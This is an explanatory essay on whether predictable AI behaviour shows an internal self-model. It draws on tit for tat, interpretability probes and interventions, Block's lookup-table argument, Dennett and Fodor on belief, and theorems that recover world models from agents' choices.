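# Does predictable behaviour show that an AI system has an internal model of its own strategies?

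## The question and the terms it needs

A program that plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be a few lines long. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. One such program cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Game theorists call this tit for tat. Anyone who watches it play a varied opponent for a while will work out the pattern and predict every later move.

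The program follows a strategy, but only the observer has a model of it. The program stores a single item, the opponent's last move, and a line of code turns that item into the next move. The program runs this line but never inspects it to determine how it plays. If someone added a text box and typed in "what would you do against a player who always defects?", nothing in the program could supply the answer.

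The case is easy because the code is short and a person wrote it. Neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, are harder because a training procedure sets billions of numbers inside them, and nobody can identify a strategy just by looking at those numbers. Language models also describe themselves ("I usually double-check my sums"), and such a description may rest on something inside the model or may just be the kind of thing people write. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out by examining what happens inside a network between input and output. In a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can produce identical outputs from identical inputs but compute them in radically different ways, one using features that hold up in new situations and the other using brittle shortcuts.

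### Three claims that sound alike

A system's policy is the complete mapping from what it has observed to what it does. A strategy is a regularity in that policy that someone can state as a rule or plan, such as "copy the opponent's last move". People who say that a system has a model of its own strategy may mean any of the following:

- The system follows the strategy. This describes its behaviour and implies nothing about what is inside.
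- The system represents its own coming actions. Some internal state encodes a move before the system makes it, and that state influences the move. Such a state is a plan representation.
- The system represents its own dispositions. It holds information about how it tends to act, and it can use that information to predict, choose or report its behaviour. This is a self-model.

People can also have a plan but lack a self-model of some of their own habits. A chess player may have worked out her next three moves without knowing that she trades queens whenever she is nervous, a habit her regular opponents noticed years ago.

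Representing the environment is also different from representing one's own strategies. A state representation concerns how the environment is now, such as the pieces on a board, and a world model concerns how the environment changes in response to actions. Showing that a network represents the board therefore does not show that it represents what it is doing.

Predictability depends on both the system and the observer's record of its behaviour. If every opponent so far has cooperated, tit for tat has cooperated in every round, and so has a program that always cooperates. An observer with this record predicts both perfectly but cannot tell which one is playing until the round after an opponent first defects. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses the general problem that an agent's behaviour in one domain may not determine its behaviour outside it, because observers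 cannot see the agent's internal model and more than one model may fit what they have seen. The paper calls an AI system weakly predictable in a changed environment if observers can rule out at least one decision under every internal model compatible with the data, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all decisions but one. (For a player with only two moves, these are equivalent.) The paper assumes that the system has an internal model and examines how far the data determine its decisions, so it leaves open the prior question of whether the system has such a model.

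A system can be predictable without being able to predict itself. The strategy tit for tat, for example, is perfectly predictable but makes no predictions. Even a system that does forecast its own behaviour might do so as an outsider would, by extrapolating from its past moves. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models have a kind of access to their own inner states that an external observer with the same behavioural data lacks. This is usually called privileged access, and a good forecast of one's own behaviour is not by itself evidence of it.

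### What makes an internal state a representation

Machine-learning researchers use "representation" for almost anything between a network's input and its output. In that sense every network has representations, so the claim that a particular network has them is trivial. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets a stricter standard with four conditions: information, exploitability, behaviour and role. An internal state that meets all four represents the feature. Yetman takes no position on whether all four are necessary, so failing one does not prove that a state isn't a representation.

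The information condition requires the state to carry information about the feature, as smoke carries information about fire. Yetman measures this with mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), and any value above zero meets the condition. H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who knows Y. If tit for tat plays an opponent who chooses each move by tossing a fair coin, the opponent's last move has an entropy of one bit. Someone who can see the stored item already knows that move, so the item carries one full bit of information about it.

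Exploitability means that the system's behaviour can depend on that information. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto. Someone can exploit the map's information about the streets if they can navigate by it, but not if they can only use it to soak up spilled milk.

The behaviour condition adds that exploiting the information enables robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that persists, or would persist, if circumstances changed slightly. Robust behaviour can be unsuccessful. A driver who aligns the map's compass rose the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but the map still helps to explain the route. Finally, the role condition requires the state to play a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but that information does not affect what the driver does, so for the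 driver the map represents streets and not ink.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that mainstream theories also require that the system be able to misrepresent the feature. Yetman drops this requirement because error and failure do not always occur together. For example, a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else still works for a driver who stays on the highways. The dispute matters little for a case like tit for tat, which can meet the requirement because flipping the stored move makes it wrong.

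That stored item meets all four conditions with respect to the opponent's last move, so even this tiny program represents one small fact about its environment. It does not represent its own strategy. Because the program always copies, its strategy is a constant with zero entropy, and no state can carry information about it in the sense just defined. Finding a self-model requires a strategy that varies, either between versions of a system or within one system as the context changes. Researchers can then look for an internal state that changes with the strategy and that the system uses when it predicts or describes what it will do.

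It is harder to say whether the stored item is a plan. It matches the program's own next move as well as it matches the opponent's last move, and flipping it flips the program's next move. Yetman's conditions don't settle the question, because they apply only to states whose job is to fit the world, and not to states, such as goals, that the world must change to fit. Taken literally, the definition above counts the item as a plan, because the item encodes a coming action and influences it. But calling it a plan explains no more than saying that it stores the opponent's last move. Calling a state a plan explains more when the state encodes an action several steps away and shapes the steps in between.

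Yetman argues that clever behaviour can't settle these questions unless we also look inside the system. In Yetman's example, Maha is driving home from work when her partner asks her to fetch the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she arrives home with the children. She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head. She may also have tried every road until one led to the school, or taken every right turn because she finds right turns comfortable, in a town where that happens to work. In this last case she conforms to a rule without representing it, much as people who jiggle a leg when anxious are not following a rule about legs. Failure would be just as inconclusive, because she could have had an excellent map and still come home alone if a road was closed.

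Yetman gives flexible behaviour some weight as evidence of representation. When a system copes with inputs unlike any it has processed before, it is implausible that the system merely retrieves stored answers from a lookup table. Representation is then a good hypothesis, but researchers still have to test it by examining the system's internal states.

### Reading and changing activations

The relevant internal states are activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input. Unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with the input. A layer of a language model produces thousands of activations for every word, but two are enough to show how the methods work.

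Imagine a small network that has learned to play tit for tat, with a middle layer that produces two numbers per round:

| Opponent's last move | Round | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| cooperated | odd | (2, 1) |
| cooperated | even | (2, 3) |
| defected | odd | (−2, 1) |
| defected | even | (−2, 3) |

The rest of the network cooperates if the first number is above zero and otherwise defects. It ignores the second number.

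A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given property from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and classifies by the sign of the total. A probe with weights (1, 0) and constant 0 reads the opponent's last move. A probe with weights (0, 1) and constant −2 gives −1 in odd rounds and +1 in even rounds, so it reads the parity of the round. Both probes are 100 percent accurate, but only the first reads a property that affects how the network plays.

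A probe's success doesn't show that the network represents the information the probe decodes. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might decode the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A powerful probe can even learn the task itself, using little information from the network. Barez and colleagues describe a check for this called a control task. Researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scores 95 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on random ones, most of its accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, since another probe might find it.

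An intervention is a deliberate change to activations, made to see whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. Suppose the activation is (2, 3), which represents an even round after the opponent cooperated. If the second number is changed to 1, the network still cooperates. If the first is changed to −2 instead, it defects, as if the opponent had defected. An intervention can also erase what a probe has found. Barez and colleagues give the formula h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, where h is the activation and w holds the probe's weights. For w = (1, 0), it turns both (2, 3) and (−2, 3) into (0, 3). The network then defects in every round, so it no longer copies its opponent. Erasing the parity of the round in the same way does not change its play.

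Researchers often do not know which value to write into a real network, so they borrow one from another run. This method is called activation patching. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with a model that completes "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". Researchers save the activations from the sentence about France, then run the model on the sentence about Germany and replace one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries information the model uses to answer.

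A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a network's activations to push its behaviour in one direction. They often compute it by taking the average activation for the wanted behaviour and subtracting the average for the unwanted one. In the toy network, the average is (−2, 2) when it defects and (2, 2) when it cooperates, so the vector towards defection is (−4, 0). Adding it to (2, 3) gives (−2, 3), and the network defects against an opponent who has just cooperated. Adding only a quarter of the vector gives (1, 3), and the network still cooperates.

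Real networks tend to spread a piece of information over many activations, so a probe or steering vector picks out a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. They also contain backups, so if an intervention changes nothing, the network may have used the state but had a second route to the same output. Yetman compares this to a house struck by lightning during a grease fire, which would have burned down with either one alone. If adding a vector does change the behaviour, that is evidence that the state has causal influence, though the vector may have altered several features at once or worked through a route that the network does not normally take. The change does not explain how the network produces the behaviour, and sometimes several internal explanations fit equally well.

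### Three levels of evidence

Probes and interventions give researchers two kinds of evidence beyond observed behaviour. van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a behavioural level (what the system does), a representational level (what information its activations encode) and a mechanistic level (whether the system causally uses that information). They illustrate these levels with a classic test from child psychology, which asks where Maxi will look for his chocolate if he leaves it in the blue cupboard and someone moves it to the green one while he is out. At the behavioural level, researchers put the question to a language model and score its answer, which may come from tracking Maxi's belief or from the puzzle's presence in the training data. At the representational level, they train a probe to decode where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it is. At the mechanistic level,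 they change the encoded belief from blue to green and test whether the model now answers that he will look in the green cupboard.

Yetman's conditions fit this scheme. A carefully chosen probe tests for information and exploitability, and interventions test for behaviour and role, so evidence from the mechanistic level matters most.

There is not much of it. The book by van Duijn and colleagues, a graduate textbook of October 2026, rates the work available on five topics for language models on their own:

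| Topic | Behavioural | Representational | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic understanding | extensive | growing | sparse |
| World models | growing | growing | growing |
| Theory of mind (beliefs of others) | extensive | sparse | sparse |
| Self-knowledge | growing | sparse | sparse |
| Consciousness | sparse | hardly any | sparse |

The ratings measure how much work exists, and a cell with many studies can contain conflicting results. Agents are language models inside a layer of code that lets them use tools and act over many steps. The evidence on their self-knowledge is sparse at the behavioural level, and the book lists none at the other two levels.

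The entries for self-knowledge look even weaker. At the representational level, the book cites work on directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. Such a direction would show at most that a model tracks which statements are true, not that it tracks how it tends to act. The finding is also fragile. Yetman describes an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes on the activations of the language model LLaMA, using true and false statements from one of the studies the book cites here. The probes were between 72 and 97 percent accurate, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. They had probably detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

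For the mechanistic level, the book cites experiments in which researchers inject a pattern into a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything, and tests of whether models explain their answers faithfully. But the faithfulness study it describes varied the prompt and compared the model's answers with its explanations, which is behavioural evidence by the book's own definitions.

The shortage is partly due to the fact that interventions require access to a model's weights, which confines most researchers to small models and narrow tasks. The developers of the largest models can run such experiments on their own systems, but van Duijn and colleagues note that independent researchers then have difficulty replicating them.

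## Predictable behaviour without a stored rule

In "A Cure for the Common Code?", an essay in *Brainstorms*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) recounts a chess programmer's complaint about a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who knew about the habit could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The program had many levels of explicit representation, but none contained anything equivalent to "I should get my queen out early", and the habit emerged from the rest of its processing.

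Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, reports the philosopher Robert Cummins's suggestion for how this could happen. Suppose the program favours moving its less valuable pieces and making aggressive moves. Less valuable pieces can rarely make aggressive moves early in a game, so the preference for aggressive moves tends to bring out the more valuable ones.

A hypothetical chess program counts, for each legal move, how many enemy pieces, including pawns, the moved piece would then attack. It plays the move with the highest count and breaks ties in favour of the less valuable piece. If both sides open by advancing the king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach a square from which it attacks three pawns. No other move attacks more than two, so the program brings the queen out on White's second turn. If both sides advance the queen's pawn instead, no move attacks more than one piece,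 so the program follows its tie-break rule and pushes another pawn.

An observer who had watched only games of the first kind would predict the queen move every time and would be wrong about games of the second kind. A programmer who wanted to remove the habit would find no instruction about moving the queen early to delete. Changing how the program counts attacks would affect how it moves every piece.

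### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguishes between behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour that is guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it truly, and is guided by the rule if the rule is among its causes. For example, the motion of the planets fits Kepler's laws but is not guided by them.

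Quine's own example is about grammar. Pupils at one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and pupils at another learn it from a streamlined modern one. Quine supposes that the two grammars state different rules but allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. The pupils end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the pupils, but each guides only the pupils who learned from it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, who learned from neither.

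Quine held that a rule guides a speaker only if the speaker knows the rule and can state it. Noam Chomsky and his followers thought that native speakers follow rules they cannot state, so that one of two equivalent grammars could be the one really in their heads. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could decide between the grammars. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is correct doesn't help if linguists have not settled what the question means. Quine wanted some further difference in what speakers are disposed to do, such as which transformations of a sentence they accept. Philosophers still argue about this, and King's *Quine and Chomsky* disputes the general view that Chomsky answered Quine.

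For language models, Quine's requirement that the rule cause the behaviour is more useful than his requirement that the subject be able to state it. A model may correctly state a rule that plays no part in its behaviour, or be guided by a rule it can't state. Researchers can test for a causal role by intervening on the model, a kind of evidence Quine did not discuss. If an internal state encodes a rule and guides behaviour, editing that state should change the behaviour as the edited rule prescribes.

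### Block's lookup table

The Danish pupils differ in how they learned, but they all understand English. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines a machine that behaves as if it understood a language but does almost no internal processing. Block is arguing against a definition, inspired by Turing's test, that counts a system as intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. The word "capacity" protects the definition from some easy objections, because someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has the capacity.

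The machine works as follows:

1. Consider every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. English has finitely many words, so there are finitely many strings, though the number is enormous.
2. A large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
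3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator replies with C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

Under the definition, this machine is intelligent. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers. If so, being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies. Block calls this view psychologism.

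The argument works only if we accept Block's verdict that the machine is unintelligent. Block defends this verdict with the case of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Jones's play is therefore no evidence of his own ability. Block also says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its strings had come together by accident, with no one's intelligence to borrow, because its processing would be just as elementary. Block admits having no account of the richness that real intelligence requires. The argument rules out one kind of processing without requiring any other, so it leaves room for Martians who think by very different mechanisms from ours.

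*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, rejects the diagnosis and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. But claims about internal models require only a much weaker premise than Block's conclusion, namely that systems with the same behaviour can differ inside. A reader can accept that without deciding what intelligence is.

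### Three programs that play tit for tat

A game of ten rounds is small enough to check this premise completely. Here are three programs that play tit for tat:

| Program | What it stores | How it chooses a move |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit program | The opponent's last move, initially set to "cooperate" | A line of code copies the stored move |
| Table | A move for every possible history | It finds the row for the history so far |
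| Self-describing program | The opponent's last move and a description of its rule: "first, cooperate; after cooperation, cooperate; after defection, defect" | It looks up the case in the description |

Each round has four possible outcomes, because each player has two moves. After t rounds there are therefore 4^t possible histories. The table needs a row for every history from which the program might have to move, starting with the empty history before round one. That makes

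4^0 + 4^1 + … + 4^9 = (4^10 − 1)/3 = 349,525 rows.

At one bit per move, these rows fit into about 44 kilobytes. The three programs make the same move on all 349,525 histories, so an observer who tried every history could not tell the programs apart by their moves.

Changing what the programs store distinguishes them. If someone flips the stored bit in the first program before round six, the program makes one wrong move and then returns to normal, because the opponent's next move overwrites the error. Changing one row of the table changes the move on one history. Changing the end of the description to "after defection, cooperate" makes the program always cooperate, which changes its move on the 174,762 histories in which the opponent has just defected.

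A programmer could get the same effect by rewriting the line of code in the one-bit program, since a computer's processor reads code much as the third program reads its description. The important difference is what else the system can do with the stored rule. Suppose all three programs get a text box, and someone asks what they would do against a player who always defects. The one-bit program still has no way to answer, but the third program can apply its description to this imaginary opponent and answer that it would cooperate once and then defect. The third program has a self-model, though a very small one.

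The table could also correctly answer a question about how it plays if someone added a row for that question. A correct self-description is also behaviour, so a system can store one and output it without consulting anything about how it plays.

### The table is too big

An obvious objection to Block is that nobody could build the conversation machine. Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block calculates that if 10^15 of them make sense (a figure Block calls arbitrary) and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, the machine would have to store (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

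Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. A definition of intelligence has to hold in every possible case, so one imaginary counterexample refutes it. This is a good reply to someone who offers a definition, but a poor one to an engineer who wants to know what is inside a particular system. The engineer can conclude that a system that converses sensibly for an hour on any subject does not contain Block's full list of strings, because storing that list is physically impossible.

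Block also suggests ways to shrink the machine. The programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or aim for the standard of an ordinary person, who gets bored and rambles. They could combine a smaller store of replies with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. They could also arrange the strings as a tree with one reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's choices create new branches.

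This last saving also works for tit for tat. If the table always makes its own moves correctly, only the opponent's choices vary, and 1,023 rows are enough for ten rounds. But Block concedes that such savings only delay the explosion in the number of rows. A fifty-round game needs about 4 × 10^29 rows to cover all histories, or about 10^15 with the saving, while the one-bit program still needs only one bit.

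The objection therefore rules out giant tables in real machines, but small tables are still possible, so a system may have memorised its answers in a narrow task or in part of a broad one. More importantly, ruling out a table does not show that a system stores its own rule. The one-bit program is compact and handles games of any length, yet it contains no description of what it does. Yetman's point that flexible behaviour makes a lookup table implausible is a reason to expect some representation inside the system, but not a reason to expect a representation of the strategy.

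Dennett raised a version of the size objection at a conference in 1978 and, according to Block, proposed amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the resources it needs. Block answers that this concedes the main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on internal processing. He also finds the amendment ambiguous, since some version of the machine may qualify if a system need only postpone the explosion for long enough, while human beings may not qualify if a system must avoid it altogether.

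### Is successful prediction enough?

Dennett thinks that we don't confirm that a system has a belief or desire by finding a matching sentence inside it. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* sets out the theory behind this view, which describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. From the design stance, the observer relies on what the system's parts are for, as with a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires.

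Predicting a chess computer's next move from the flow of electrons, or from millions of lines of code, would take an enormous amount of effort. Someone who assumes that the computer wants to win and has the position right can rank the twenty or thirty legal moves and expect it to play one of the best four. Dennett calls anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way an intentional system. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour more efficiently than studying its construction would, and no further fact about sentences hidden inside it could make the attribution false.

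Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" explains why this way of attributing beliefs isn't arbitrary, though it can seem to lower the standard for having them. A pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every item, even if noise partly hides the pattern. Whether such a description exists does not depend on anyone's wishes. By this standard, tit for tat is a real pattern in the table's behaviour, since two short clauses replace 349,525 entries. Someone who read every row without noticing it would have missed a fact about the program.

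Dennett also imagines a robot, Ruth, that runs a perfect model of the psychological processes of a woman, Mary. If Mary has a certain belief, then on his account Ruth has it too. A second robot, Sally, runs a program that is equivalent to Ruth's but computes things differently. Sally may hesitate in different places and make different slips, but the same beliefs and desires predict her actions just as well, so Dennett concludes that she shares them. Denying this, he argues, would make belief depend on details that talk of belief was never meant to explain.

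Dennett has applied the intentional stance broadly, even to clams and thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of beliefs and wants is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The one-bit program would probably fail this condition, because the stored bit already explains every round in the same way.

Jerry Fodor, whose theory of thought Dennett was criticising in the essay with the chess program, held that beliefs and desires are real internal states with definite contents, and that they cause behaviour. Fodor called this view Intentional Realism, according to Dennett's 1988 review of Fodor's *Psychosemantics*. Chandler quotes its slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The argument for the view is that saying someone went to the fridge because she wanted a beer seems to name a cause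 of her going. A pattern in her behaviour is not a cause of that behaviour, so "because" must refer to something else.

Fodor could accept that people will go on saying the chess program thinks it should get its queen out. According to Chandler, Fodor compares this to the use of the word "water", which people applied to all sorts of impure liquids before chemists identified H2O. For Fodor, the core cases are attributions that refer to a real inner state, and the others may be convenient but explain nothing.

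Chandler looks for a position between the two, proposing that a system can tacitly believe or want something if one of its traits has a suitable function, even when no internal state represents it. This excludes the planets, because their orbits have no function. Chandler then says that the chess program tacitly wants its queen out early, which assumes that the program is designed to make early queen moves. That seems wrong, because the rival programmer mentioned the habit as a weakness, which makes it look more like a side effect.

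Dennett and Fodor disagree about whether the attribution needs an inner counterpart to be true. They do not have to disagree about what the chess program contains. Dennett's own claim is that it contains no such instruction, and he makes the same point about hamsters. If hamsters turned out to make decisions as a good Bayesian would, updating on evidence by the rules of probability, he would not expect to find formulas of probability theory in their brains. (He does think that structure matters. A brain as uniform as jelly could not think.)

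Citing the intentional stance to show that a predictable AI system has an internal model of its strategy therefore misreads Dennett. He thinks prediction can establish that a system has a belief because the belief need not be a separate internal item. Fodor thinks the internal item is necessary, and on his view successful prediction does not establish that it exists. On either view, inferring a stored rule from predictable behaviour requires additional premises, such as those of the theorems that recover a model of the environment from behaviour, or evidence from inside the system, such as researchers have obtained for chess networks that look ahead.

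### Explaining a decision without opening the system

For some purposes, nobody needs to infer an internal model from predictable behaviour. Zerilli argues that people who want to know whether an automated decision about them was justified, such as a refusal of parole, often need only an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals, if it is brief enough to understand and reliably predicts the system's outputs. We rarely ask more of human officials. When a council bans tall buildings, it gives its reasons without describing what happened in its members' brains.

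Zerilli gives the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because the wolves in its training pictures usually stood in it. The explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" is enough to reject the classification, since snow is not part of being a wolf. This holds whether or not some internal state encodes that belief. Another example is a tool that scores offenders' risk of reoffending. It uses 137 variables, but researchers could predict its scores from only two, the offender's age and number of previous convictions.

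Zerilli points out that someone could simulate a system and predict its outputs perfectly without getting any closer to understanding why it produces them. A predictive explanation can also name the wrong factor. Suppose a risk model uses age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data, but does not use race itself. An explanation that cites race may predict the scores well, but it is false as a claim about what the model computes. Zerilli calls it somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it exposes a correlation that matters to the people concerned.

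Zerilli's argument covers systems trained to reproduce labelled examples and assumes that they are too simple to have hidden motives. Zerilli also accepts that some cases need a deeper explanation. One medical model associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A doctor who took the association at face value might have considered these patients low-risk. Explaining the association required knowledge of the hospitals as well as the model. Repairing or controlling a system also takes more than a summary that predicts its behaviour. A player can beat the chess program by knowing that its queen comes out early, but its programmer has to find out which preferences bring the queen out.

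## When behaviour does reveal a model of the world

Some mathematical results let an observer infer a model from behaviour alone. These results require a premise about how well the system performs, which predictability does not establish. The best known comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that successful control requires a model of the thing controlled. They hoped the proof would found a "theoretical neurology", since the brain regulates its owner's survival and so would have to model its surroundings.

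### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a regulator and the rest of the system jointly determine an outcome. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, the regulator is the hunter's brain, the rest of the system includes the bird and the gun, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible, so that the outcome varies as little as possible. (By this measure, a hunter who always misses does as well as one who always hits.)

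Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Outcomes would vary less if it more often used the response that leads to the more common outcome, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any one event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and discarding all but one of them doesn't change the outcomes. The resulting regulator has one fixed response to each event, and Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system.

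"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System", the title of Conant and Ashby's paper, is a stronger claim than the one they proved. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, such as one that picks at random among equally good responses, but they set these aside as unnecessarily complex.

A bigger problem is that their definition of a model is so easy to satisfy. If closing a greenhouse's shutter keeps the inside at 18 degrees in any weather, a regulator that always keeps it closed is optimal and simple. Its rule maps both frost and sunshine to "closed", so it counts as a model of the weather even though it carries no information about it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection. Even a mapping whose responses differ between events is at best a state representation, because it only matches responses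 to current events and doesn't predict what the environment will do after an action.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) gives a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator but allows the model to be trivial. It also treats the model as part of a stance that an observer may take towards the system, rather than a property of the system alone. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds the original theorem of no immediate use for neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

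The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view to Conant and Ashby in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). According to Richens and colleagues, he proposed that the world is its own best model, and that agents can produce all intelligent behaviour by continually interacting with their surroundings, without explicitly representing them. A robot built this way would look at the room again instead of consulting a stored map. Richens and colleagues grant that engineers have since built agents that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit world model. Such agents may still have learned a model that nobody designed, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues gives conditions under which they must have.

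### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P that does not depend on earlier states or actions. The agent can reach any state from any other and always observes its current state. A world model is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities, with a limit on their error.

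The agent receives goals. A simple goal is to reach some state, or to take some action in it, now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is its depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might be asked to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

Richens and colleagues measure the agent's competence by its failure rate, δ, relative to the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The theorem requires the agent to meet this standard for all goals up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small set of them. It also assumes that the agent never chooses at random, but makes no assumptions about its design or training.

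Suppose an observer wants to know how likely a sticky door is to open when a robot pushes it. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- flash a green light, then push the closed door ten times and have it open at most k times;
- flash a red light, then push the closed door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so all it can do is choose the likelier alternative, and its first action reveals which one it chose. If the door opens with probability 0.3, the chances are as follows:

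| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

The observer raises k until the robot switches from red to green. A perfect robot switches at 3, and dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives the right answer, 0.3. A robot with δ = 0.1 must also switch at 3, because at every k one alternative is clearly better. A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose an alternative that is only half as likely as the better one, so it may switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model.

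The error of each estimate P̂ has the following bound:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

To derive the bound above, let N be the number of attempts and k* the value of k at which the agent switches. Given the failure rate, the chance of k* or more successes and the chance of k* or fewer are both at least (1−δ)/(2−δ). By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, k* therefore lies within 1/√(1−δ) standard deviations of the expected number of successes, NP. One standard deviation is √(NP(1−P)), and dividing the distance by N gives the error in the estimated probability. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, reaching the right state to act and getting the required result, and the opening signal takes one more. The depth n is therefore 2N + 1, and substituting for N gives the bound.

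With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11, which allows five attempts, and 0.07 at depth 101, which allows fifty. Even for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent keeps up that rate to depth 1,001. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

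Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random wandering, from 500 to 10,000 steps long. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. The procedure can therefore work in cases the theorem does not cover.

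The experiment is weaker evidence about agents built without a model, because its agents planned with an explicit one, even though the procedure had no access to it. The procedure would also be slow in a realistic environment, since even this small one has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

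The bound is useless at depth 1 because its denominator is zero. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about agents whose goals concern only the state immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices don't narrow the possible values of any transition probability.

An agent at a vending machine with two buttons presses the left one whenever it wants tea. This is the best choice whether the left and right buttons deliver tea 90 and 80 percent of the time or 2 and 1 percent. If both buttons work equally well, either choice is optimal, whatever the shared probability. The proof uses this last case, because any pattern of choices is optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects. The choices are therefore compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

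An agent with immediate goals may have a world model, but it can succeed without one. Neither theorem applies to tit for tat, because it receives no goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

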